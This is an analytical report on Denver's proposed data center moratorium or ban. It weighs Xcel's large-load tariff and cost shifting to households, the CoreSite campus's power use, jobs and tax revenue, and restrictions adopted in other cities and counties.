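change in other customers' costs = added cost of serving the data center − the data center's payments

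Suppose a data center pays Xcel $30 million a year. If serving it adds $20 million to Xcel's annual costs, other customers save $10 million. If Xcel has to build a new plant and the added cost is $40 million, other customers pay $10 million more. The PUC's rules determine how much of that increase households pay.

Xcel has to start building years before a data center reaches full power, which makes the second outcome more likely. If the data center closes early or never opens, its payments stop but the cost of the new equipment remains.

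In one scenario Xcel modeled, new large customers would not pay enough to cover the cost of transmission upgrades. The scenario, described in *Answer Testimony of Courtney C. Fieldman* (Fieldman, 2026), adds 2,000 MW of these customers. Upgrades to the shared transmission network would cost about $124 million a year, but the new customers would pay only about $95 million a year toward transmission at standard rates. Spread evenly over Xcel's 1.6 million Colorado customers, the $29 million gap would be about $18 each per year. Xcel says it would check for such gaps and could add a surcharge for large customers in a later rate case. Fieldman, who works for an energy efficiency nonprofit, replies that a later surcharge could not recover money from a customer that had already left.

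### How much electricity CoreSite would use

A building's annual electricity use depends on its average power draw:

megawatt-hours a year = average megawatts × 8,760 hours

At a constant 18 MW, CoreSite's first building would use about 158 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. The average Colorado household uses 8,302 kilowatt-hours a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* (2026). The building would therefore use about as much electricity as 19,000 households, close to the figure Plautz reported.

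The table also shows use at half of full draw, which CoreSite gives as its usual average.

| CoreSite campus | Constant full draw | Half of full draw | Households at half draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| First building, 18 MW | 158 GWh | 79 GWh | 9,500 |
| Three buildings, 65 to 75 MW | 569 to 657 GWh | 285 to 329 GWh | 34,000 to 40,000 |

With cooling and other overhead, the first building would use about 170 to 200 GWh at full draw. Opponents have said the whole campus would use as much electricity as about 100,000 homes, according to Westword's *Denver Mayor Wants to Pull the Plug on New Data Centers…for Now*. That would require a constant draw of about 95 MW, well above the best-supported estimates for the campus.

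Denver has more than 300,000 households. If each used the state average, they would use about 2,500 GWh a year in total. The full campus would add demand equal to 11 to 13 percent of that at half draw, or 23 to 26 percent at full draw. Its share of all electricity used in Denver would be much smaller, because offices, factories and other businesses also use a great deal.

Actual use is lower than the maximum because tenants fill a colocation building gradually, their servers are not always busy, and cooling takes less power in winter. But low average use does not reduce the cost of serving a data center by the same proportion. Xcel needs enough power plants and lines for the hours when demand is highest, and a data center may be near its own maximum on the same hot afternoons when other customers use the most power.

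Xcel's Colorado customers draw about 8,600 MW at the summer peak, according to CRES, the renewable energy society that supports local moratoria. The full CoreSite campus would add less than 1 percent to that peak, but this is still a large load for a single customer. For comparison, Denver International Airport peaks at about 50 MW.

### Xcel's demand forecast

Xcel expects large customers, mostly data centers, to account for two-thirds of its new electricity demand in Colorado. In April 2026 it said it would need 950 MW of new generation for them over the next five years, The Colorado Sun reported. CoreSite's two unbuilt buildings would draw roughly 45 to 53 MW, or about 5 percent of that. Even if Xcel's forecast includes them, a Denver ban would not prevent most of the expected growth.

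The forecast is uncertain because developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing a site. In a six-month period spanning 2024 and 2025, seven potential data center customers withdrew requests to Xcel for 4,000 MW, and more than a dozen new ones asked for 3,500 MW.

Xcel asked to add up to 14,000 MW of power plants for $22 billion. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission approved about 6,000 MW, partly out of concern that the data centers might never arrive. In its November 2025 decision, the commission objected that Xcel's proposal would have made customers pay for "massive amounts of new generation" before data centers had signed contracts. It also noted that Xcel was unwilling to share the financial risk.

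Building too little generating capacity also causes problems. Xcel wants to spend more than $77 million to secure enough for 2027 and 2028, according to *Xcel Energy's worries about short-term resource adequacy* (Best, 2026). CRES says a $500 million Coca-Cola bottling plant near the airport fell through because Xcel could not commit to supplying it with power. With so little spare capacity, a data center could raise bills and delay another employer's connection to the grid.

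Data centers could reduce both risks by cutting their electricity use when the grid is short of power. Two federal energy commissioners, Rosner and Chang (2026), urged Xcel's Colorado utility to consider having large customers operate flexibly and pairing them with new generation. They preferred these measures to "the draconian steps of denying requests for new service".

### The proposed large-load tariff

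A large-load tariff sets special electricity prices and contract terms for very large customers. Xcel filed one on April 2, 2026, after the PUC ordered it to. The PUC suspended the tariff on April 30 for review, and it has not taken effect. The PUC's *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026) admitted Denver, Google, the Data Center Coalition and others to the case. The Colorado Coalition for a Livable Climate, an advocacy group, listed public hearings for August 25 and October 20. The PUC does not appear to have ruled since.

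As proposed, the tariff covers new customers that need at least 50 MW and existing customers that expand by at least that much. Its main terms are:

- **Contract length.** The customer signs up for at least 15 years, including up to five years to reach full power.
- **Minimum bill.** The customer pays demand charges on at least 80 percent of the power it reserved, even if it uses less.
- **Exit fee.** A customer that leaves early gives two years' notice and pays all the minimum bills left on its contract.
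- **Upfront money.** A $120,000 deposit and the cost of required studies bring the initial outlay to $600,000. The customer also provides security equal to six months of operations.
- **New equipment.** The customer pays for the generation it requires and the lines that connect it to the grid. It pays a prorated share of upgrades that also serve others.

Consumer advocates have been fairly positive. Joseph Pereira, director of the state's Office of the Utility Consumer Advocate, called the proposal "a good framework" for protecting other customers. Other states are adopting similar terms. In May, Minnesota regulators approved an Xcel tariff with a 15-year minimum and an 80 percent exit charge, according to Fresh Energy's *Regulatory statement* (2026).

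#### Where costs could still reach households

Fieldman's main criticism is that a customer can reduce the power it reserves, which also lowers its minimum bill and any later exit fee. Xcel would charge for the reduction, but she argues the charge might not cover the cost of equipment already built.

For example, a data center that has reserved 100 MW and has 120 months left on its contract would have a minimum bill based on 80 MW. If it cut its reservation to 60 MW, the minimum would fall to 48 MW, and it would pay a reduction charge for the 32 MW difference over all 120 months. At constant prices, the reduction charge plus the remaining minimum bills would equal what the customer owed before.

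The reduction itself is therefore less of a loophole than Fieldman suggests. Her argument that the original minimum may be too low is stronger. A data center that pays for 80 percent of its reserved power for 15 years may not cover the cost of its lines, because Xcel sized them for 100 percent and will charge customers for them over a much longer period. Fieldman wants the reduction charge to cover the full remaining cost of that equipment, and she wants a rule that bars Xcel from collecting any shortfall from households or small businesses.

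In July 2026, Virginia regulators ordered Dominion Energy to propose rules requiring large customers to pay upfront for certain transmission facilities built for them, minus the revenue Dominion expects from those customers. An upfront payment is safer for households than an exit fee because the utility already has the money if the data center closes.

#### Why CoreSite might avoid the tariff

CoreSite's first building is too small to reach a 50 MW threshold, and the tariff applies only to customers that request service after it takes effect. The other two buildings would together add 45 to 53 MW, which could be just above or below the threshold. If CoreSite added them one at a time, each addition would be well below it.

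*Answer Testimony of Alexander Squires Lopez* (2026) argues for a threshold of 20 MW and says Xcel has produced no engineering or cost analysis to support 50 MW. Squires Lopez also cites the 20 MW threshold that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, proposed for registering data centers and other computing facilities. That proposal concerns reliability rather than prices, so it supports his threshold only indirectly.

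Colorado's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter* says that new customers using 20 to 50 MW "may also be subject to the tariff". If the PUC adopted a 20 MW threshold and counted expansions on the same site together, the tariff would probably cover CoreSite's remaining buildings. Most existing data centers would still be exempt, since CRES counts only two of the 57 data centers in Colorado at 20 MW or more.

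A large data center could also try to get below the threshold by generating some of its own power. Fieldman gives the example of a 65 MW facility with 20 MW of on-site generation, which would normally draw only 45 MW from the grid. Xcel might still need to supply all 65 MW if the generators failed. Fieldman recommends counting the facility's total demand, including the part its own generators meet.

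Nationally, however, the average size threshold for large-load tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025, as has the number of tariffs (Martucci 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*). A high threshold may suit a state where developers want campuses of several hundred megawatts, but it fits Denver less well because the city's largest data center project would be about 70 MW.

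### What the price studies measure

Studies of data centers and electricity prices have reached different conclusions partly because they measure different prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in a 2025 study that states where electricity demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 generally had smaller increases in average retail prices. This pattern is consistent with new customers helping to pay for existing plants and lines.

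The finding is only modest reassurance for households. Large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than homes, so adding them can lower the average price even if no household pays less. The effect of new demand on prices also depends on spare capacity, and states that had it before 2024 may not have it now.

The strongest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 mostly eastern states. PJM holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for future years. In 2025 its independent market monitor recalculated the 2025–26 auction, leaving out existing and forecast data center demand, and concluded that this demand had added about $9.3 billion to the cost. Because one price generally applies to all the capacity bought for an area, a shortage raises payments to old plants as well as new ones.

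Xcel's Colorado customers are not exposed to PJM's auction. They pay for Xcel's own plants and power contracts at prices the PUC regulates, so a shortage would raise their bills mainly through new construction and expensive power purchases. PJM's experience shows the risk of demand outrunning supply, but its figures cannot be applied to a Denver bill.

Regulators can change how much utilities charge households, even in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. Dominion proposed a transmission charge that would have added $2.90 a month to a typical residential bill, but regulators approved an increase of about $0.94. Neither figure isolates the effect of data centers. Oregon regulators have put more of the cost on large customers, raising Portland General Electric's rates for them by 29.7 percent, according to CRES.

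#### The 267 percent figure

Westword reported in February that electricity costs had risen by "up to 267 percent" over five years in communities that share a power source with data centers. The figure comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg News analysis of wholesale prices, not household bills. Bloomberg compared prices at thousands of points on the grid with data center locations, and 267 percent was the high end of the increases it found near them.

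The wholesale price is what utilities and other buyers pay for power before it reaches customers. A household bill also includes the cost of local lines, billing and other services, and many utilities own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from swings in wholesale prices. The Bloomberg analysis does not suggest that household bills rose 267 percent, which would turn a $100 bill into $367. It also could not show that data centers caused the whole increase in wholesale prices, since fuel prices and congested power lines affect them too.

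#### Xcel's current rate increase

Xcel's Colorado bills were already going up while the PUC reviewed the tariff. In November 2025 the company asked for another $356 million a year, which would have added about $9.94 a month to the average residential bill. It later agreed to a $225 million settlement and submitted it to the PUC on June 2, according to EUCI, an energy industry training company. The rate case is separate from the large-load tariff, and the size of the increase is not enough to tell how much of it, if any, is due to data centers.

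### If the same data center went to Aurora

The PUC sets Xcel's prices by type of customer, not by city. Households in Denver and Aurora pay the same basic rates and share the cost of the same power plants and main transmission lines. If Denver refused a 50 MW data center and the company built it in Aurora, Xcel would need about the same generation, so Denver customers would save almost nothing.

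Aurora already has a much larger project, the QTS campus, where the first building alone is rated at 177 MW, more than twice CoreSite's entire planned campus. QTS paid Xcel $28.1 million for a line that can carry almost 1,000 MW to the site. That payment kept the cost of the connection off other customers' bills, but it did not cover the power plants the campus would need.

A ban would help Denver customers more if it sent the data center to another state or kept it from being built at all. Moving it to another Colorado utility's territory could also help, though sometimes only partly. United Power, a cooperative north of Denver, told the PUC that large customers on its system might still depend on Xcel's transmission lines.

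Even then, the saving would probably be small. In the 2,000 MW scenario that Fieldman cites, the transmission shortfall is about $14,500 per megawatt each year. At that rate, CoreSite's two unbuilt buildings would cost other customers about $725,000 a year, or roughly 45 cents per Xcel customer. This rough estimate leaves out new power plants, and a single project can cost much more if it triggers a major upgrade. But if the tariff worked as Xcel promises, a ban would save other customers nothing and might leave them with less help paying for the existing grid.

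Denver can probably protect its residents' bills better at the PUC than through zoning. A lower size threshold or a larger upfront payment would apply to new data centers throughout Xcel's territory, including those in Aurora. Denver joined the tariff case partly because costs could shift to existing customers.

### Denver's climate targets

Denver aims to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 65 percent from 2019 levels by 2030 and to eliminate them by 2040. The city told the PUC that poorly regulated growth in data centers could make its climate policies harder to carry out. A city's emissions total normally includes emissions from generating the electricity used within its borders, so CoreSite's campus would add to Denver's total for as long as Xcel burned coal or gas.

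If a ban moved a data center from Denver to Aurora, Denver's emissions would be lower but Xcel's would be about the same. A ban would reduce overall emissions only if it led to less computing or moved computing to a cleaner grid.

Xcel has to cut its emissions by 80 percent by 2030. Best (2026) reports in *Can data center developers help Xcel Energy drive down emissions?* that Jack Ihle, the company's vice president for data centers and large loads, said it could do that and still serve new data centers. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful, estimating that five large data centers proposed or under construction in Colorado could use about a third of the renewable electricity the state is likely to generate in 2030. That estimate assumes all five are built and run at full power all year, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

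Delays in closing coal plants would make the target harder to reach. A proposed agreement would let Xcel run its Comanche 2 coal unit through 2027 (Best, 2026, *How long should Xcel keep this coal plant running?*). CoreSite's first building is too small to explain such an extension, but several campuses the size of QTS's could make it harder for Xcel to close its remaining coal plants on time.

The proposed tariff would not require data centers to use clean power. Its clean energy program, for technologies such as geothermal plants and long-duration batteries, is optional, according to RTO Insider's *Xcel Files Large Load Tariff Proposal in Colorado* (2026). Xcel would encourage, but not require, data centers to cut their electricity use for 80 to 100 hours a year when the grid is strained. Fieldman wants data centers that cut their use to get a credit on their minimum bill, unless they do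 it by switching to diesel generators.

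## Jobs, tax revenue and where projects would go instead

Opponents of a ban argue that it would deprive Denver of the jobs, tax revenue and fast online services that new data centers would bring, and make companies in other industries hesitate to invest there. The tax argument is the strongest. Data centers provide few permanent jobs for what they cost, and there is little evidence that restricting them drives other employers away. Denver would also lose little before 2030, because the only project a ban is known to block is an expansion of CoreSite's campus, which the company does not expect before then.

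### Construction work and permanent jobs

CoreSite plans to hire about 20 long-term employees to run its first building. The figures for the whole campus come from a 2024 presentation by Denver's economic development office. 9NEWS quoted the presentation when CoreSite was seeking its $9 million tax incentive.

| | First building | Three-building campus |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | About 20 | Up to 75 |
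| Construction jobs | 250 at peak | 175 on an average day |
| Investment | More than $250 million | Up to $2.25 billion |

The first building costs about $12.5 million for each permanent job. Its construction crew is more than ten times the size of its future staff, but most of the crew will leave when the building is finished.

Sergio Cordova of the pipefitters' local told the council that maintenance and retrofitting after construction also help sustain apprenticeships, The Gazette reported. He has a point, since CoreSite's 20 employees probably do not include outside contractors, but nobody seems to have published how many hours of contract work a Denver data center provides. The city's existing data centers would still need pipefitters under a ban, unless the ban also stopped operators from replacing or upgrading their equipment.

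CoreSite also says that each direct job in the industry supports more than six jobs elsewhere. At that ratio, its 20 employees would support at least 120 other jobs, but the company does not say how many would be in Denver. Such ratios usually come from input-output models, which *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* describes as a sum:

total jobs = direct jobs + suppliers' jobs + jobs supported by workers' household spending

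These models count gross jobs. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to work on a data center, the model counts the data center job but does not subtract the hospital job.

#### What independent studies found

Data centers' net effect on jobs is hard to measure because companies tend to build them in places that are already growing. A simple comparison with other counties would credit the data centers with growth that would have happened anyway.

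*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) estimated in May that the median county gained about 4,400 private-sector jobs within six years of getting its first large data center. Bahar and Wright later expanded their sample from about 770 data centers to 1,500 and compared the places that got them with places where companies had canceled 52 announced projects. The revised estimate, reported in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, is roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county and no change in wages. The newer comparison is more convincing because the canceled sites had also attracted data center companies, but 52 projects is a small sample and some of those places may have had problems of their own.

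The revised study also found that telecommunications employment grew around hyperscale campuses but not around colocation data centers. CoreSite's project is a colocation data center, the type with the smaller employment benefit. Tenants of these buildings may have no staff nearby.

Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* compared employment before and after data centers opened in Texas with trends in other counties. It found about 195 more nonresidential building construction jobs per opening, but no statistically detectable net gain in information industry jobs.

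Two other studies are more favorable to data centers. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* describes research by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, who found that county employment rose by about 3.5 percent after a data center opened. The gains were in metropolitan counties, where suppliers and skilled workers are already close by. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also found higher employment, along with higher house and electricity prices. To avoid crediting data centers with growth that was already under way, they used each county's distance to long-haul fiber and its 1980 share of the nation's urban college population to predict where the industry would expand. But counties with those advantages may have grown faster anyway as more business moved online.

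Yue and Zeng found job gains in metropolitan counties like Denver, but their 3.5 percent increase cannot apply to each new building there. Denver has more than 500,000 jobs, so each building would have to add at least 17,500. CoreSite's hiring plan is a better guide. If the city's 2024 estimate is right, Denver would lose up to about 55 permanent jobs and several years of construction work if a ban stopped the second and third buildings. Some of the tradespeople could work on a data center in a suburb instead.

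### Which taxes a data center pays

A data center owner pays property tax on the land and building. Businesses in Colorado also pay property tax on their equipment, which in a colocation building includes the tenants' servers. When a company buys servers it pays sales tax, or use tax if the seller did not collect sales tax. Denver's own rate is about 5 percent, on top of the state's 2.9 percent:

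city sales or use tax = taxable purchases × about 5 percent

A tenant that installs $100 million of servers owes the city about $5 million in tax, and owes tax again when it replaces them several years later. A warehouse on the same land would also generate property tax, but its occupant would rarely buy that much equipment.

CoreSite says its first building will generate more than $200 million in local sales and use taxes over 20 years, plus $5.5 million a year in property tax. The $200 million figure is probably too high for one building. The city's presentation gave "over $200 million" as the total for all three buildings and their customers, and CoreSite attributed the sum to the campus in its written answers to residents.

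The $200 million may also include the property tax, so adding the two figures on CoreSite's page could count that tax twice. CoreSite says the money would support Denver's public schools, which rely heavily on property tax. If all of the $2.25 billion investment were taxable, a 5 percent tax on it would raise about $113 million, and 20 years of property tax at $5.5 million a year would add $110 million, for a total of about $223 million, which is close to CoreSite's figure.

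CoreSite says it has generated more than $5 million in tax revenue for Denver in over 20 years, not counting what its customers paid. That is less than one year of the property tax it now predicts. The comparison does not disprove the forecast, because CoreSite's older data centers are smaller and it only recently bought the building that houses one of them. But it is a good reason for the city to ask how much tax its existing data centers and their tenants pay.

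If tax revenue rises in proportion to power, a ban would cost roughly $7 million a year. The two unbuilt buildings account for 42 of the campus's 60 critical megawatts, or 70 percent, so their share of the $200 million in tax revenue would be $140 million over 20 years. The annual loss equals 3.5 percent of the $200 million budget gap the city has been trying to close, although some of the money would go to the schools instead of the city. The net loss would be smaller if another business used the land.

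#### How tax breaks change the sum

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1030* (2026), the final cost estimate for the failed incentive bill, shows how much an exemption can reduce the taxes data centers pay. It assumes that three data centers would have qualified in 2027 and invested a total of $1.5 billion. Exempting that investment from the 2.9 percent state sales and use tax would have cost the state $43.5 million. As more projects qualified each year, the annual loss would have grown from $4.4 million in the first budget year to $59.1 million in the third.

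These are losses to the state, not to Denver. The bill left local sales taxes to cities, so Denver could have kept its 5 percent tax while the state gave up its 2.9 percent.

Peter Orazem, an economist at Iowa State University, told Axios that other industries are better for creating jobs but that future property tax revenue could justify data centers (*Colorado lawmakers advance tax breaks for data centers*, 2025). A local government can give up this revenue, however. Douglas County, south of Denver, offered two prospective businesses at a data center site a full rebate of its share of the tax on new equipment for up to 35 years.

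CoreSite built its first building without the $9 million it had requested from Denver, so the incentive would have paid for something that happened anyway. But when the company dropped its request in 2024, its spokesperson said city support would be "crucial to future phases of development", according to Government Technology's *Denver Data Center Won’t Pursue Tax Breaks Amid Concern*. If she was right, Denver might have to give up some tax revenue to get later buildings, or might not get them even without a ban.

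### What Denver's existing data centers do

CoreSite lists banking, streaming, telehealth, emergency calls and remote work among the uses of its data centers. The reasons for hosting these services in Denver differ, and for some services there is hardly any reason to do so.

The strongest case for a central location is the Denver Gas and Electric Building downtown, the city's main carrier hotel, where telecom networks connect to one another. According to Converge Digest, it houses CoreSite's first Denver data center, as well as an exchange where networks pass traffic directly to one another and a private connection to Google's cloud. About 100 of its tenants are there mainly for these connections. Without a local exchange, data sent between two Denver networks might have to travel through another city. The networks would all have to move together to recreate the exchange elsewhere.

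Other customers need to be near their users because distance adds delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so the minimum round-trip delay is:

delay in milliseconds = 2 × distance in kilometers ÷ 200

The round-trip delay between Denver and a server in Dallas, about 1,070 kilometers away, is roughly 11 milliseconds, and real cable routes add more. That can matter for online games, voice calls and some financial systems, but hardly at all for email or stored backups. The delay to a server 15 kilometers away in Aurora is only 0.15 milliseconds. CoreSite's argument that data centers must be close to the people they serve therefore supports building in the Denver area, but gives little reason to build inside the city limits. CoreSite's new building depends on fiber links to its two downtown data centers, and a suburban building could use similar links.

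All of these services would keep running under a freeze on growth. CoreSite expects its new building to meet its customers' needs for the foreseeable future, so those customers would probably not run short of space in Denver before the 2030s. After that, they might pay higher rents or put new servers in the suburbs while keeping their network connections downtown. CoreSite could benefit from a ban, since it would keep competitors from building new data centers in the city.

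The freeze could affect customers sooner if it covered expansion inside existing buildings. CoreSite plans to add about 3 megawatts at the Gas and Electric Building, which would nearly double its data center there. If Denver wants to keep its network hub useful, it could allow this kind of expansion even under a ban on new data centers.

### Whether a ban would deter other businesses

Daniel Riley of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation told the council that the moratorium "sets a troubling precedent" for how the city deals with business. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says local moratoria signal that an area is "closed for business" to other major projects as well, The Colorado Sun reported.

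Council member Paul Kashmann replied that Denver was no longer open to harmful unregulated businesses. This is a good defense of a pause that leads to rules, but a weaker defense of a ban, because a ban would also turn away data centers that complied with every rule the city could write. Riley's objection would therefore be stronger against a ban than it was against the moratorium.

Neither side has produced evidence that companies in other industries leave places that restrict data centers. Most of the restrictions are too new to study well. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban by October, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), so a company that wanted to avoid all of them would have far fewer places to go.

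Data center companies often have their offices and their data centers in different places. Tract, a data center developer, is based in Denver. Yet one of its vice presidents says large technology companies avoid building in Colorado because it has no state sales tax exemption, Route Fifty's *Bill to provide tax breaks for data centers reintroduced by Colorado lawmakers* (2026) reports. CoreSite has its headquarters downtown and recently renewed the lease for more than 11 years. It employs over 200 people in Denver and pays them a total of more than $32.5 million a year. These jobs are worth far more to the city than the 20 at the new building, and a ban on new data centers would not directly affect them.

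For some employers, available electricity may matter more than the city's attitude to data centers, as the failed Coca-Cola bottling plant suggests.

### Where projects would go

The Colorado Sun compares data center construction in the West to a balloon that bulges in one place when squeezed in another. The comparison fits some data centers better than others.

The largest projects in neighboring states were never likely to come to Denver. Oracle's Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico would use 2,500 megawatts, about 38 times as much as CoreSite's full campus. A project near Utah's Great Salt Lake, backed by the television investor Kevin O'Leary, could use up to 9,000 megawatts. Crusoe and Tallgrass announced a campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2025 that would start at 1,800 megawatts. The New Mexico and Utah projects would generate their own power from natural gas.

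A Denver ban would not determine whether hyperscale campuses are built in rural Colorado, because Denver has little land for them anyway. CoreSite paid about $2.4 million an acre for its Denver site, based on the sale price reported in Data Center Dynamics' *CoreSite seeks tax agreement for Denver data center*. At that price, land for a 1,000-acre campus would cost about $2.4 billion, even if a developer could find 1,000 adjoining acres. Developers also have rural options in the state. Logan County, in northeastern Colorado, lifted its moratorium after adopting rules and expected a proposal worth up to $15 billion on land now used mostly for winter wheat, according to Pagosa Daily Post's *How to View Denver’s Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*.

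Colocation data centers are more likely to move, but only a short distance. The Colorado Municipal League's *Data Centers* (2026) counts 60 data centers in Colorado, 59 of them in the Front Range urban corridor. If Denver refused a new colocation center, the center's customers would still want space near their users and the downtown exchange, so a suburb would be the obvious alternative.

Sites near Denver are becoming harder to find. Aurora had rejected a moratorium by August but passed one in November that lasts through September 2027 (Harford, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*). Jefferson County and Broomfield have also halted new projects. Longmont, however, allows data centers of up to 100 megawatts, enough for CoreSite's entire campus. Colorado Springs appeared ready in June to accept a new data center, but it is too far south to be a close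 substitute for a site in Denver.

For now, a ban would probably move most colocation growth to places in the region that still allow it, and Denver would lose the tax revenue. If most of the suburbs also kept data centers out, companies would have to use existing buildings more intensively, serve Denver from farther away or do without some of the space. The region would have fewer new data centers, but mainly because many local governments had refused them at once, rather than because of Denver's ban alone.

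## What bans, caps and pauses have done in other places

Other local governments have tried all three outcomes that Johnston named. Full bans are rare, and voters passed most of the documented ones. Size limits range from 50 kilowatts, which excludes any commercial data center, to 100 megawatts, which would allow CoreSite's whole campus. Pauses are by far the most common. Few have ended, and local governments replaced most of those with rules that still allow data centers.

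### Permanent bans

Monterey Park, a city in Southern California, permanently banned data centers by public vote. Measure NDC passed by 10,321 to 1,362, with 88 percent in favor, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The measure put the ban in the city's general plan, which guides its zoning, and only another public vote can reverse it. A ban that Denver's council passed as an ordinary text amendment to the zoning code would be much easier to undo.

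Five more places adopted full bans on November 3, 2026: one in California, one in Florida and three in Ohio. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favored limits in 40 of the 41 local contests that day. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Mandan, in the same state, votes on a ban in December.

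The 40 results were less drastic than some coverage suggested. In Bonatesta's breakdown, voters approved five full bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoria and seven other measures, such as zoning rules, and defeated 13 measures that favored data centers. Nine of the 40 measures were only advisory. These figures do not support Mahoney's (2026) claim, in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, that outside Harwood, voters either banned construction or halted every planned data center.

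Mahoney puts the overall vote against data centers at 77 percent. That figure comes from places where the issue was already contentious, since more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. In Ohio, where 21 municipalities voted, a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped many of them draft the wording (Whalen 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). But a recent Gallup poll found that about 70 percent of Americans oppose data center construction in their town, so the ballot results may be close to general opinion.

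Few councils have gone as far as voters. In Fresno, California, council member Nick Richardson proposed a citywide data center ban, which was on the council's agenda for September 3. The City of Fresno's *Initiating a Text Amendment to Chapter 15 of the Fresno Municipal Code* (2026) would only start the process, and the council would still have to vote on the amendment. Fresno is a better comparison for Denver than Monterey Park because it has more than half a million people, and it would use the same legal tool as Denver.

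No court appears to have ruled on any of these bans. They are better evidence about politics than about law.

#### Boulder County's 50-kilowatt limit

Colorado's nearest equivalent to a ban is in Boulder County, northwest of Denver. On November 10 the county commissioners voted unanimously to prohibit data centers with more than 50 kilowatts of computing load, which also ended the county's moratorium, according to *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers* (VandenEinde, 2026). Smaller data centers need a special review and are allowed only in two industrial zoning districts. The rule covers only unincorporated land, so it does not apply in the cities of Boulder or Longmont.

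County staff first proposed two versions of a 75-kilowatt limit. One made small data centers an industrial use that needed a special review, and the other only barred larger ones. The commissioners adopted the first version with a lower limit.

Boulder County told residents that 75 kilowatts was equivalent to the average daily energy use of 2.5 homes. That is far too low. A constant load of 75 kilowatts uses 1,800 kilowatt-hours a day:

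75 kilowatts × 24 hours = 1,800 kilowatt-hours

The average Colorado household uses about 23 kilowatt-hours a day, so the correct comparison is about 79 homes. The county may have divided the data center's daily use by a household's monthly use, roughly 700 kilowatt-hours. The adopted limit of 50 kilowatts is about what 53 homes use.

Even when calculated correctly, the limit is tiny for a data center. CoreSite's first building is designed for 360 times as much computing power as the limit allows. A business could still run a few racks of servers on county land, but not a colocation center.

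Boulder County finished its rules in just over five months, partly because the commissioners had already expressed interest in prohibiting data centers when they ordered the work in June. Johnston promised "guardrails" when he announced Denver's moratorium, and his working group has a much more open question to answer. Boulder County also had far less to lose than Denver, which has about 50 data centers, because the county's unincorporated land is mostly rural.

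### Limits on size

Longmont, which lost its fracking ban in court in 2016, chose a cap for data centers. In June 2026 its council limited their energy use to 5 percent of the region's grid, or 100 megawatts, according to Wilson (2026) in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*. Turner and Paterson (2026) report in *Why Longmont leaders said no to massive data centers in town* that the council acted before anyone had proposed a very large data center there. The cap has therefore not blocked a known project, and nobody can yet tell whether it has deterred developers.

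Other Colorado limits are tighter. In April, Weld County changed its code to allow data centers of less than 50 megawatts in unincorporated industrial areas and created a special review process that requires a public hearing. Larimer County's draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts or more, according to The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts* (2026). The draft divides smaller ones into three tiers by peak power: less than 1 megawatt, 1 to 10, and 10 to 30.

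In November, voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed a measure that requires a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or needs more than half a million gallons of water a day, Bonatesta reports. The table shows how four of the rules in this section would apply to CoreSite's Denver campus. It includes the power needed for cooling and other overhead where a rule counts it.

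| Rule | First building, about 20 to 22 MW | Full campus, 65 to 75 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Boulder County, 50 kilowatts | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Larimer County draft, 30 MW | Allowed in the top tier | Prohibited if the county counts the whole campus |
| Grove City, 20 MW | Probably needs a public vote | Needs a public vote |
| Longmont, 100 MW | Allowed | Allowed |

A limit's effect on CoreSite would depend on how high the city sets it and what the city counts. Under Larimer County's draft rules, CoreSite's second and third buildings might each pass if judged separately.

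Rules can also allow for very large projects. Logan County adopted rules, lifted its moratorium, and then expected a proposal worth up to $15 billion. In Box Elder County, Utah, a dispute over a project called Stratos instead led the county to ban large data centers and adopt guidelines for smaller ones, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

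#### Minneapolis and the "de facto ban"

On November 12, the Minneapolis City Council narrowly passed an ordinance that would have required every new data center to get a permit approved by the council. The ordinance was the second choice of people who wanted a ban, according to *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (MPR News, 2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, saying that last-minute changes would create "a de facto ban" (Fitzgerald, *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor*, 2026).

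Frey's objection is plausible, but whether it holds depends on how much discretion the council would have. If the code sets fixed standards, a developer who meets them has a good argument for approval, but if the council can refuse for almost any reason, few companies will spend money on a site before the vote.

On November 20, the Minneapolis council fell short of the two-thirds of its members needed to override the veto, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026). The same day, it sent a new ordinance to the planning commission, which will hold a hearing on December 14. The City of Minneapolis expects the council to vote on December 17.

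By then Minneapolis's six-month moratorium had expired with no new rules to replace it, according to McBride (2026), *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*. Developers can now apply under the old rules, at least until the council passes new ones. Denver could end up in the same position in May 2027 if its council and mayor disagree late in the process and haven't already extended the moratorium.

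Minneapolis also cannot write its own rules for building components or systems, because Minnesota has a statewide building code. The city warned residents that it could not address some of their concerns in the way they might expect. Denver already restricts gas appliances in some new buildings, so it has more room to regulate equipment as well as land use.

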